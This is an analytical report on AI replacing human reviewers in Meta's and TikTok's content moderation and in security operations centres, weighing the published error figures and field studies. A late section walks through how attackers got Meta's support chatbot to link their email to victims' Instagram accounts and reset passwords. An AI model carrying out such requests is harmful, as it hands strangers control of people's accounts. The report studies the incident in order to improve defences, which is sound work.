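In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules "over the next few years" and rely less on the outside companies that employ many of its reviewers. It reported that in early tests the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, made over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. Meta claimed to cover the languages of 98% of people online, having previously covered about 80 languages.

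According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), AI would take the lead in content enforcement only after it had consistently done better than the existing systems in all of the company's tests. People would still write the policies, train and evaluate the models, and make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, which are among the most serious reviews. Meta was therefore planning to automate much of the remaining work.

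The Oversight Board hears appeals against Meta's decisions. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, saw possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and less disturbing work for reviewers. But they asked Meta to publish its test results, particularly on how the models perform in different cultures and in conflict zones. They also asked for regular audits of the models' actual decisions, so that people could use the results to retrain the models.

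The change came sooner than "the next few years". In June the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced about half of human review requests, and that Meta wanted to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), the newspaper's sources expected savings of billions of dollars and thought Meta was mainly trying to pay for its huge investments in AI. Meta denied this and pointed to better quality.

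Reports disagree about when AI began handling half of Meta's content reviews. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* puts it in 2025, while Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, gives one half as the share in late June 2026. Meta was already relying more on AI for enforcement in May 2025 (WYSU, 2025), but in March 2026 it still described itself as beginning to deploy the more advanced systems. That would be an odd description if those systems had been doing half of the reviews by December 2025. We can say with confidence only that the share had reached about half by June 2026.

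Hutchinson's headline is also overstated. The 90% target applies to review requests about certain types of content, and Meta has not announced that it will dismiss 90% of its reviewers. Similarly, the one-half figure is not a share of all moderation decisions, because classifiers were already deciding many cases that never became requests for human review.

On 25 November, the Guardian published accounts from Meta employees who spoke anonymously. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that one of them had repeatedly tried to contact teams about a problem and found that the teams no longer existed. Meta had halved some teams. Employees complained that the AI misses nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removes posts that should stay up. They also said it had become much harder to get mistakes corrected, even for people who know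 someone at Meta.

These employees can see things that outsiders can't, but they are a small and probably dissatisfied group, and some may fear for their own jobs. Their accounts are good evidence that teams disappeared and that appeals became harder to pursue, but weaker evidence that the error rate rose, because people who handle complaints mostly see mistakes.

Some of the employees also thought that AI had helped Meta draw attention away from controversial decisions about political posts. According to Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), the moderation system combines language models with older classifiers, and thousands of constantly changing factors affect how it treats a post. The employees did not rule out political motives but found them hard to verify. Meta denies enforcing its rules according to people's politics. If its own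 staff can't work out why a post disappeared, they can't easily object, and the protection that Kulveit and colleagues hoped human staff would provide is already weaker.

### What 13% fewer mistakes would mean

Meta's main reply to its critics is that its newer systems make, on average, 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more actual violations. Both percentages are relative to human performance. If people make 10 mistakes in every hundred decisions, the AI makes 8.7. If people find 60 of every hundred violations, the AI finds 66 and misses 34. At Meta's size this would still be a real improvement, with 1.3 million fewer mistakes over a hundred million decisions in the first example.

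However, the average error rate can fall while the system gets worse for some users. Suppose people make 10 mistakes per hundred posts in every language. The AI lowers this to 8 on 90% of posts but raises it to 15 on the other 10%, which are in languages it handles badly. The overall rate falls by 13%, to 8.7, while users of those languages face 50% more mistakes. Meta's figures and its employees' complaints about languages other than English could therefore both be true.

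Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes that the figures come from internal tests that nobody has independently verified. Meta has not explained how it ran the tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included. A wrongly removed joke and a missed threat might count equally. It is also unclear which people the AI outperformed. Meta says it compares the models with its most experienced reviewers, but its condition for deployment is that the models do better than its current methods. Those include contractors and older classifiers, which could be a much lower standard.

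The March results are another reason to break the figures down by policy area. If the AI makes over 60% fewer mistakes than people on sexual solicitation but only 13% fewer on average, and the two sets of tests are comparable, then the reduction must be smaller than 13% in at least one other area. In some areas, the AI could make more mistakes than people.

Meta also gave the same two percentages to the Financial Times in June and as the result of its "latest tests" in November. Between those dates, it was changing the model. The Financial Times reported that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and had told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark. The new model may have done exactly as well as the old one, or Meta may have kept quoting an old result, which wouldn't necessarily apply to the new model.

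An AI with a lower error rate than people can also make more mistakes in total. If people make 10 mistakes per hundred decisions and the AI makes 8.7, the AI will make more mistakes once it decides about 15% more cases than they do. One of the employees worried about this because machines decide so much faster than people.

Even if the 13% figure is correct, it doesn't justify removing Meta's reviewers from every kind of case. In DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, the AI was much more accurate than the raters on average, but the raters did better on the 15% of sentences where it was least confident. The useful comparison is between the AI alone and the AI with reviewers on its uncertain cases, taking into account what each costs. Levi and colleagues found that professional reviewers did better than general-purpose models on brand-safety videos. But those models were older, and Meta can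 train its models on its own reviewers' decisions, so its claim is plausible. Meta could settle much of the argument by publishing the results by language and policy area, along with a sample that outsiders could check.

### Banned accounts

Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, she learned that Meta had flagged both accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review. *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (Constantin, 2026) recounts this and other cases that the New York Times investigated.

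Another case was that of Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years. Meta deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material, but hackers had taken control of them. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the newspaper intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have a person review appeals.

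Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper had asked about. If so, these cases are not evidence that the new language models are less accurate than people, although critics often use them that way. They are better evidence about appeals, because someone who investigated Rodney's account properly could have noticed the break-in, whichever program had banned her.

Constantin describes Meta as giving AI more power over appeals, whereas Meta said in March that people would make the final decision on disabled accounts. We don't know whether anyone read Hanson's appeal. Because she was in the EU, Article 20(6) required qualified staff to supervise the decision. If none did, Meta broke the law. If someone did, the review failed to correct what Constantin calls a wrongful ban. In that case, requiring a human reviewer would not have been enough unless the reviewer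 also had the time and authority to look into the account.

### Counting takedowns from outside

Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship, has tried to count such cases. Its reported figures for Meta's platforms are 210 account takedowns in all of 2025 and, according to Infobae, 514 in the first half of 2026, which is nearly five times the monthly rate. Several news reports of the Guardian's article gave the 2026 figure for Meta as 657, which would be more than six times the monthly rate, but according to Infobae those 657 incidents were on all platforms.

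The count could have grown for several reasons. An organisation that becomes better known receives more reports, even if platforms behave as before. 7amleh, another monitor, records violations against Palestinian content, and its *Quarterly Report* (2026) warns that a sharp fall in June may reflect less reporting. Repro Uncensored's cases also come in clusters, so a single wave of bans against one community can change the total a great deal.

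Many of the takedowns may have had nothing to do with AI. In CIVICUS Lens' *Fundamental rights are not optional for technology companies* (2026), the group's director, Martha Dimitratou, describes people in Albania who used repeated copyright complaints to get activists and journalists removed. One of them admitted to being paid to do it. In Turkey, the restrictions coincided with a government crackdown. Some accounts that supported President Lula disappeared from Instagram before Brazil's election, but Meta says most of its removals in Brazil followed court orders or electoral rules. A company has to carry out such orders whether it uses AI or people to moderate content.

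So the counts don't give an error rate or show that language models caused the increase, but they do identify groups worth checking, such as queer venues and reproductive health providers. Dimitratou says that platforms often ban these groups under rules on prescription drugs or sexual solicitation that have little to do with their work. A classifier can plausibly mistake a clinic's advice for a drug advertisement. Infobae reports that of 296 cases with a reported appeal, only 98 had a documented reply, and nobody knows how many of those replies came from a person.

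Counting wrongful bans also misses the harmful posts that stay up. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, reported 253 Instagram accounts and posts that it considered hateful or extremist. Instagram removed 19, or about 7%. According to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue* (2026), Instagram said in 20 cases that it didn't have the capacity to review the report.

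The low removal rate partly reflects a disagreement over rules, because Meta had relaxed its restrictions on speech in January 2025. The league's view of what counts as extremist may also be broader than Meta's. The 20 unreviewed reports are harder to justify, though a shortage of reviewers is not new. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) reports that Meta said it left some reports without human review, depending on how serious the threat was and how far the post might spread, but declined to say how many. If language models are as good as Meta claims, their most useful role in moderation might be reading reports that nobody reads now, which would not require any reviewer to lose a job.

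### TikTok's 91%

TikTok announced in August 2025 that it would cut its London trust and safety team as part of a shift towards automation. Two months earlier it had promised to expand in Britain. About 400 moderators lost their jobs before Christmas, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. The announcement came a week before a vote on forming a union. Former employees have taken the company to an employment tribunal, and TikTok calls their claims baseless. Because the reason for the cuts is disputed, the cuts are poor evidence that TikTok found its reviewers unnecessary.

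Some of the work may also be moving abroad instead of disappearing. Wootton-Cane reports in *Why UK TikTok employees are considering legal action as whistleblowers speak out* that, after the announcement, TikTok advertised internally for moderators in Morocco. Moderators in London feared that cheaper replacements abroad might lack the cultural knowledge to judge British videos.

TikTok says automation identifies and takes down 91% of the content it removes for breaking its rules. This figure is a share of removals, so it measures neither recall nor precision, and it can rise when moderation gets worse. Suppose a platform removes 100 harmful videos, of which software takes down 91 and human reviewers 9. If the company then dismisses some of its reviewers and the rest find only 4, software accounts for 91 of 95 removals, or 96%, although the software has not improved and five more harmful videos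 stay up.

To judge the 91% we would also need to know how many of the automatic removals were mistakes. One moderator told Wootton-Cane that the software sometimes mistakes a hand shaped like a gun for a real gun, and that a model meant to detect blood often flags stains on a wall. These are one worker's examples, not a measurement, and people no doubt make odd mistakes too. TikTok's figures do show that automation handles a very large volume of clear cases, and the company says it has cut moderators' exposure to graphic content by 76% in a year.

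### Where new labels come from

Meta trained its moderation models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise online. These decisions are especially useful examples because a person has reviewed a decision again after a user objected to it. When Meta makes appeals harder to pursue, it harms banned users and loses some of its best examples of what its systems get wrong.

Old moderation decisions go out of date as companies change their rules and users invent new slang. Moderators at TikTok described "cat and mouse" games in which users combine emojis in ways that the software doesn't recognise as a violation. A model could learn the new code from a few hundred labelled examples, but someone has to notice it first. If a company instead trains the model on the model's own verdicts, each comment it wrongly passes is labelled harmless in the training data.

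Meta takes the opposite view of work against adversaries, and lists drug sales and scams, where people keep changing their tactics, among the tasks better suited to AI than to human reviewers. It has some evidence for this, since its system stopped an account takeover by combining a login from a new place, a changed password and profile edits, each of which looked harmless to a person. The system found this pattern by combining signals that a reviewer may never see together, whereas Mims thought people were better at spotting patterns from very little information.

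Still, we can't tell from 5,000 newly caught scams a day how many the system missed, or how long it would take to notice a trick designed to get past it. KataGo was far better than any person at ordinary Go but kept losing to the ring attack. Spammers, however, leave more traces than Go players do, in user reports and in the accounts they share, so a company that employs people to study those traces has a good chance of finding the trick.

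Fewer reviewers could do that work if the company gave them the right cases. If a model makes about 9 mistakes per 100 decisions, reviewers can measure its error rate to within about one percentage point by checking a random sample of 3,000. At 30 seconds each, this takes 25 hours. Checking ten policy areas in each of the EU's 24 official languages would take 6,000 hours, or a year's work for three or four people. Difficult posts take longer than 30 seconds, and the company would want more than one opinion on some of them. Even if this made the checks several times more expensive, they would cost very little compared with what Meta reportedly expects to save.

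Missed violations take much more work to find. Meta estimates that adult nudity and sexual activity make up around 0.1% of what people see on Instagram. To find a hundred examples, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 randomly chosen posts, which would take more than 800 hours for a single policy area. A company can reduce this work by sampling more heavily from accounts and topics that seem suspicious, but it will then find mainly the kinds of abuse it already suspects.

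Meta's 0.1% estimate for nudity on Instagram also depends on the people who label the sample. The estimate rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributes the apparent increase to better training for reviewers and changes in how they work, which affected how they labelled the posts, so the amount of nudity may not have changed.

Meta is now starting to use AI to estimate how much harmful content remains, too. If the model that makes this estimate misses the same posts as the model that removes harmful content, the estimate will be too low. Meta could detect this by having people label part of the sample without seeing the model's answer. It would need to keep enough reviewers who know the languages and the current rules, including for languages in which it receives few complaints.

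## Field studies of security operations centres

Security analysts have to know their network, just as content moderators have to know the current rules and slang. At one large university, a detection rule raises an alert whenever a machine contacts an address used for Cloudflare tunnels, which let outsiders reach a computer behind a firewall. An intruder might use a tunnel to get back in later, but students at this university run their own devices, and it isn't unusual for them to set up a tunnel.

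Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent 14 months in this university's SOC for *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026). Two of the researchers worked there as entry-level analysts, and they built an AI agent that investigates alerts and drafts reports. The agent's verdict was "uncertain" on 15 tunnel alerts that the analyst closed as harmless. The analysts knew how common tunnels were on their network, which is the base rate in Axelsson's formula, but the agent had no tool that could look this up.

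*Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) lists other information an alert usually leaves out, such as scheduled maintenance and which machines the business depends on. An administrator who turns off a server's protection software and copies its disk looks much like an intruder, unless the analyst knows the server is under maintenance that night.

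*Non-Disruptive Disruption*, by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, reports on six months inside a company's SOC, where analysts often had to ask employees whether they had carried out the logged activity. The company operated in several countries and replies could be slow, so analysts sometimes had to lock the account of someone who had done nothing wrong.

Analysts can document their unwritten knowledge, but doing so takes time. The company's analysts were willing to document their procedures for an AI tool that writes database searches, but the work lagged until the SOC's director required it. The university could likewise tell its agent that tunnels are common there. The agent could then clear most tunnel alerts by itself, but it would also be more likely to clear an alert about an intruder's tunnel. When few tunnels are malicious, each alert warrants less suspicion, but the alerts still need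 to be checked.

### Learning from analysts' verdicts

Software can also acquire this kind of knowledge from analysts' verdicts. The best-known early example is AI², which researchers at MIT and the start-up PatternEx described in 2016. Three statistical methods scored logged events by how unusual they were, and an analyst labelled the highest-scoring ones as attacks or harmless. A second model learned from the labels and helped choose the next events to show. The analyst might see 200 events on the first day, but only 30 or 40 within days, because the system had learned which unusual events were harmless.

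In a test on 3.6 billion log lines from three months of activity, AI² detected about 85% of attacks, roughly three times as many as the statistical methods caught without an analyst's labels, and raised about a fifth as many false alarms. This is good evidence that a fairly small number of human verdicts can greatly improve a detector. But the detection rate can only be calculated from known attacks, so it excludes any that nobody found.

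AACT, a 2025 system, also learns from analysts' past decisions and removes from the queue any alerts it predicts are harmless. Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou report in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* that AACT cut the workload in a real SOC by over 60%. Its developers reported a false-negative rate of 1.36%. That rate is measured against analysts' verdicts, so if analysts habitually dismissed a certain kind of attack, AACT would learn to dismiss it too and the rate would not include the error.

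### What analysts asked a language model

In *LLMs in the SOC* (2025), Singh, Tariq and colleagues studied how 45 analysts at the security company eSentire used GPT-4 over ten months. The analysts sent it 3,090 queries, or about seven per person per month. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that 31% of the queries were about understanding or writing commands and 22% were about writing or editing text. Some analysts used the model regularly, but 41% of the conversations were one-offs.

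In a trial that the Australian research agency CSIRO ran with eSentire, only 4% of analysts' requests to ChatGPT-4 were for a direct answer, according to Digitalisation World's *Enhancing cybersecurity with ChatGPT-4*. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* concludes that analysts preferred evidence and context for making their own decisions. They used ChatGPT-4 to interpret obscure commands and polish reports, but made the final judgements themselves.

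Another possible explanation is that analysts had little reason to ask GPT-4 whether an alert was real, because a chatbot that can't look at a client's network is in a poor position to judge. An explanation can also effectively settle the question, since an analyst who learns from GPT-4 that a command downloads a password stealer hardly needs to ask for a verdict. The logs come from one company and don't show how often GPT-4's explanations were right.

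### Faster resolution at Microsoft's customers

Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, examined how long organisations took to resolve security incidents before and after adopting Microsoft's Security Copilot. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among organisations that did not adopt the tool from the change among those that did. If resolution time fell from ten hours to six among adopters and from ten to nine among the others, the estimated effect would be a reduction of three hours. This removes any trend that affects both groups equally, such as a month with fewer attacks.

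Adopting Copilot was associated with a reduction of about 30% in the average time to resolve an incident. All three researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells Copilot, and they acknowledge that the study can't establish that Copilot caused the reduction. Organisations chose whether to adopt it, and those that did may also have been hiring analysts or fixing their procedures.

The bigger problem is that time to resolution measures only speed, so an analyst who wrongly closes a real attack after two minutes improves the average. In Microsoft's randomised trials of Copilot, researchers could score the answers for accuracy, but those trials used simulated attacks.

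### An agent that drafts the report

The university's agent did much more of the analyst's job than GPT-4 did at eSentire. It searched the logs, looked up suspicious addresses, identified the device and its owner, and wrote a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It could not close a case, disable an account or change anything on the network. In the last four months of the fieldwork, the SOC's more experienced analysts could choose to use it on real cases.

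At first, analysts hardly used the agent. Its reports described in words what each database had returned, and since a language model can make up such results, analysts had to repeat the searches to check them. The researchers then had the software attach screenshots of the original pages, which the model could not fabricate. Analysts used the agent on three cases in the four weeks before this change and on 105 in roughly two months after it. People also did well in DeepMind's fact-checking experiment when they could see the evidence.

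Analysts reused at least some of the agent's text in 98 of the 108 cases. They were more selective about its conclusions, and removed its recommended action in 34 cases. The paper's counts also make it possible to work out how each kind of verdict fared:

| Agent's verdict | Cases | Analyst's final verdict |
|---|---:|---|
| Harmless | 38 | Harmless in all 38 |
| Uncertain | 40 | Harmless in 26, uncertain in 12, malicious in 2 |
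| Malicious | 30 | Malicious in 22, uncertain in 1, harmless in 7 |

The analysts did not approve everything. In one of the seven cases where they changed "malicious" to "harmless", the agent had made a plain mistake. The alert mentioned known malware as background, and the agent reported it as present on the machine. The researchers considered the other six judgement calls. In four of them, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, so the analysts saw no need to act.

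But analysts never overturned any of the 38 "harmless" verdicts. All 38 may have been correct, but this study had no independent check on accuracy, and in Microsoft's phishing trial, wrong "harmless" verdicts misled analysts most. Banstola and colleagues suggest that future studies could hire other analysts to redo some of the cases. Redoing the 38 would be particularly useful, because a mistake there would leave an intruder on the network, while most of the corrections analysts made only saved unnecessary work.

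Much of the text in the analysts' reports came from the university's current agent, so training the next agent on them would carry the same risk as training a moderation model on its own verdicts. Albanese and colleagues propose that a researcher check such records before they are used for training, which reduces the risk but adds another task for a person.

The agent probably saved time, but how much is uncertain. The three most frequent users closed cases in a median of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes, and the researchers estimate that the agent saved 30–50% of their time. They had no measured times for work without it, so the estimate relies on what analysts said. The slowest of the three thought that the agent saved ten minutes per case, but had earlier said that a routine case took eight minutes by hand.

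An earlier paper by Banstola and colleagues did measure both, on eight cases that two of the agent's builders handled once with it and once without. Total time fell by 36%. The order strongly affected the result, because anyone handling a case a second time already knows the answer. The agent saved 56% of the time on the four cases they first did by hand, but only 4% on the four where they used the agent first. First attempts alone averaged about 10 minutes with the agent and 16 without; this comparison avoids the order problem but involves different cases. The result is encouraging, but eight cases are very few, and the builders knew how to use their own tool well.

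In another of their cases, an analyst's review led the agent to correct a mistake. The agent had classified an alert as a database attack and recommended isolating the server. When the analyst told it to read the actual traffic, it found a request for an ordinary picture with "Reverse" in the file name, a word that also appears in some database attacks. Albanese and colleagues ran a similar agent on ten cases, and it found relevant information in eight. In the other two, it invented or mixed up details such as internet addresses, then looked up the details it had invented.

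Xinming Ou of the University of South Florida is an author of all four of these fieldwork papers, which probably describe only two workplaces, the university's SOC and the company's. The papers are good evidence of what kinds of knowledge analysts use, but they can't show how common each kind is elsewhere, or whether a bank's analysts would treat the agent's drafts the way students do.

### Five levels of autonomy

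Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, propose a scale for how much a SOC should leave to AI, modelled on the levels used for self-driving cars:

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Investigate and respond by hand |
| 1 | Ranks alerts and suggests steps | Make every decision |
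| 2 | Prepares a response | Approve important actions |
| 3 | Handles defined tasks by itself | Watch, and take unusual cases |
| 4 | Runs most of the SOC | Audit results and set policy |

In this report's terms, a person is in the loop for important actions at Level 2 and on the loop at Level 3. The university's agent was at Level 1 because it could investigate but not respond.

Mohsin and colleagues also give a formula for choosing the level:

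A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

A is autonomy, C is task complexity, R is task risk and T is trust in the AI, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much complexity and risk count. With both weights at 0.5 and trust at 0.5, the hardest and riskiest task gets A = 0.5, which is Level 2. The AI gets more autonomy as trust rises.

The formula handles risk poorly because when T = 1, A is also 1, however risky the task. T, which stands for trust, depends on the AI's past performance, its uncertainty and how well it explains itself. KataGo would have scored very well on past performance and uncertainty just before it fell into the ring trap. A SOC's record of past performance is also likely to leave out the attacks it never found. The deferral rule handles risk better, because a more accurate reviewer is always more valuable when errors do more harm.

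The researchers tried the framework only in a simulation. In war games on a model of a seaport's computer network, attackers tried to sabotage depth sensors, a conveyor belt and a driverless train, while the defenders had an AI assistant. The assistant worked mostly at Level 2, and at Level 3 for some low-risk tasks; Level 4 remains a proposal. The researchers report that the share of false alarms fell from 70% to 35% and the average time to resolve an incident from eight hours to 90 minutes. These are large gains, but the researchers developed the assistant themselves, and they did not compare the five levels with one another.

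### When approval takes too long

The best argument for full autonomy is that an intruder can spread while a person decides whether to approve a response. CrowdStrike, which sells automated defences, reported that in 2024 criminals took an average of 48 minutes to get from the first machine they broke into to another. The fastest took 51 seconds. The university's analysts took about 8 to 21 minutes per case once they had opened it, so if they had started at once, they could often have finished before the average intruder reached a second machine. They would have been too slow to stop the fastest, and at night there may be nobody to open the case.

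Alert volume is the other part of the argument. Mohsin and colleagues cite a survey in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. Even at 7.6 minutes each, reading them all would take about 570 hours a day, or 71 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Nobody looks at the ignored alerts now, so an AI agent that caught only half of the attacks among them would be an improvement, provided its false alarms didn't overwhelm the analysts.

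Response speed matters less when nobody has noticed the intruder. Mohsin and colleagues cite IBM figures showing that it takes an average of 204 days to identify a breach and another 73 to contain it. Removing a ten-minute approval does not shorten the 204 days, although an AI that reads the ignored alerts might.

Whether software should isolate a machine without human approval depends on the machine. Suppose wrongly isolating a laptop wastes one hour of an employee's work, while letting an intruder spread from it wastes 500 hours. Immediate isolation is then worthwhile even if only one alarm in 100 is real. The same calculation can favour waiting when the machine is a hospital's server, so a person should normally approve that step. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) reports that practitioners consistently see AI as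 an aid and not as an autonomous system. Using AI only as an aid may be wise for the hospital server, but it could needlessly delay isolating the laptop.

Very little independent evidence exists on agents that do this unaided. AACT's results come from its developers, as do those from the war games. In the war games, the assistant isolated machines and blocked addresses, and the defenders had to reverse some of the blocks. In a live SOC, each such block would interrupt someone's work. A buyer would want to know how often this happens and how quickly someone notices, which average response time and queue size don't measure.

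### Counting the attacks nobody saw

Recall is as hard to measure in a SOC as in moderation. Analysts learn of some attacks only when a customer finds stolen data for sale or an intruder demands a ransom. These attacks are certain to be real, but analysts may not hear of them for months.

A random sample of closed alerts gives faster results. If one closed alert in 1,000 hides a real attack, a sample of 3,000 will contain about three such alerts, enough to show a problem but not to measure it precisely. This method cannot detect attacks that never raised an alert.

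The organisers of a war game know everything the attackers did, so they can count what the defenders missed, including attacks that set off no alarm. But people can only stage attacks they can think of. KataGo's developers could have staged games against every known style of play without finding the ring attack. A SOC that lets an agent close alerts should therefore pay people to invent new ways to get past the agent, as well as to check the agent's work.

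### Who is behind the accounts

Mims's main security example was monitoring for influence operations, in which someone secretly runs accounts to sway public opinion. These investigators start with leads instead of alerts. Software can find hundreds of accounts that post the same text or use the same equipment, but these could belong to a government, a marketing company or enthusiastic volunteers. A platform can remove fake accounts without knowing who runs them, but it needs much more evidence to publicly accuse a government.

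In May 2024, Meta and OpenAI both reported on a campaign about the war in Gaza and attributed it to STOIC, an Israeli political marketing company. Meta had removed 510 Facebook accounts, which commented on the pages of politicians and news organisations. OpenAI had found that the campaign used OpenAI's models to write articles and comments. Each company could see only part of the operation, so both attributions to STOIC together are stronger evidence than one alone, though they are not fully independent if investigators shared information.

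In 2025, Anthropic described a harder case, in which a commercial service used Anthropic's model Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas on Facebook and X and to decide when each should comment on, like or share a real user's post. Anthropic's investigators looked for misuse with software that summarises and groups large numbers of conversations. They thought the operation resembled the work of a state but could not confirm who was behind it.

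In these cases companies still leave attribution to people, which supports Mims more clearly than Go does. But the cases don't show that software would do it worse. Nobody can score investigators the way Microsoft scored its phishing analysts, because the people behind these operations rarely confess and companies publish only the operations they found. Accountability is the stronger reason to keep people, because a company that accuses a government of running fake accounts needs someone to answer for the accusation.

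## Incidents with and without a person in the loop

A company may have to explain a serious failure of a live system to a regulator or a parliament. These explanations often include details that error rates leave out, such as who saw the warning and what they could have done about it. But the failure of a process that nobody was checking doesn't show that a person would have prevented it, because people in the same position sometimes make the same mistake.

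### An assistant that gave away Instagram accounts

In December 2025, Meta introduced an AI assistant for people who had lost access to their Facebook or Instagram accounts. In March 2026, it announced that it was extending the assistant to all accounts, with the ability to reset passwords. According to *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, Meta launched the chatbot because users had long been unable to get human support.

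Attackers used the assistant to steal Instagram accounts. An attacker would make their connection appear to come from near the owner's home, ask for a password reset, and tell the assistant to link a new email address to the account. The assistant sent a code to the new address, and the attacker used it to set a new password and lock the owner out. TechCrunch's *Instagram is alerting users who were targeted by hackers* (2026) reports that no Meta employee or contractor took part in these chats.

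The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the start of the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. Hackers may have known about the weakness earlier, as Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites a report that they had discussed it on Telegram since March. According to Krebs on Security (2026), instructions began to spread on several Telegram channels on 31 May, the day Meta discovered the problem. That weekend, hackers also posted pro-Iranian images from the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior Space Force official. Meta probably learned of the attack from this publicity rather than from its own monitoring, although it has not said so.

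Meta told Maine that the breach affected 20,225 people. It explained how it counted affected users in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general about 37 users there. Meta counted users whose passwords had been reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an intruder had probably entered. It called the count an upper bound because some of the people who logged in may have been the real owners. SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse* applies the same caveat to the total. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, gives the number as "at least 20,225", which wrongly presents the upper bound as a minimum.

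Meta announced on 1 June that it had fixed the problem, but the next day TechCrunch found more users reporting stolen accounts and hackers claiming that the method still worked. Some of those users may have been slow to notice an earlier theft, and people who sell stolen usernames have a reason to exaggerate. Most reports list the Obama White House account among the hacked accounts. Meta confirmed that someone had hacked it but disputed that they had used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026).

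### Whether two-factor authentication worked

Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Early reports disagreed about whether it stopped the attack. MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) said the assistant appeared to have bypassed it in some cases, and Android Authority warned that users had no real way to protect themselves even with it turned on. But according to Krebs on Security, the hackers said their method failed against accounts that used two-factor authentication, and Meta told Nebraska that an intruder could log in only if the owner had not turned it on.

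A correction that Engadget published on 10 June probably explains the confusion. Attackers could reset a protected account's password but could not get into the account. An owner who found that a stranger had changed their password might reasonably have concluded that the protection had failed.

Meta's total doesn't show who is right, because it excludes protected accounts by definition. The hackers' statement is better evidence, since they had little reason to understate their method's power. If they were right, ordinary software stopped the attack on every account whose owner had turned it on, without anyone at Meta having to notice the attack.

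### Missing controls or a gullible chatbot

Several experts blamed the system's design rather than the chatbot's intelligence. Brian Westnedge, of the security firm Red Sift, told Reuters that Meta had given the model privileged actions without the access controls that should go with them. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought Meta should never have let a support bot skip through the whole recovery process. He thought the attack hardly counted as prompt injection, in which an attacker words a request so that a language model ignores its designers' instructions, because these attackers had simply asked for what they wanted.

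The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts* relays another description of the problem, the "confused deputy", an old kind of security failure in which a person can get a program to use privileges on their behalf that they don't have themselves.

Meta's own explanation supports the experts. Meta said that a bug in a separate piece of code stopped the system from checking whether the email address belonged to the account, so it sent reset links to unfamiliar addresses instead of rejecting them. Meta added that the tool itself had "worked properly", although it helped strangers get into other people's accounts. Meta also has an interest in blaming a bug, which is easier to fix than a bad decision to automate. Still, if the check had worked, an attacker's persuasiveness wouldn't have mattered, because the chatbot would not have controlled where the link went.

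The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) argued in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* that Meta had probably blocked this tactic, but that there were many others and nobody could block them as a class. He concluded that language-model chatbots are not trustworthy enough for this job.

Schneier's objection matters most for an owner who has lost their email account as well as their password. A rule that rejects every unfamiliar address would lock this owner out permanently. A person or program has to decide whether they own the account, and a chatbot that accepts whatever people tell it is a bad choice. Automatic identity checks may not be enough either. The Decoder repeats a security blog's claim that attackers passed Meta's check by turning victims' public photos into realistic selfie videos.

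Missing access controls are a good explanation of this breach, but Schneier is probably right that better controls would not make the assistant safe for every case. Meta could let software handle requests that involve a known address and send the rest to trained staff. That would follow the deferral rule and also prevent an attacker from choosing which cases the chatbot decides.

### Would an employee have stopped it?

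The Next Web says a human support agent would have verified the caller's identity before changing the address. A well-trained agent probably would have, but this is far from certain. The same article says thieves used to steal valuable Instagram names by bribing telecom employees to move a victim's phone number to another device. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that attackers can trick human support staff in much the same way they trick chatbots.

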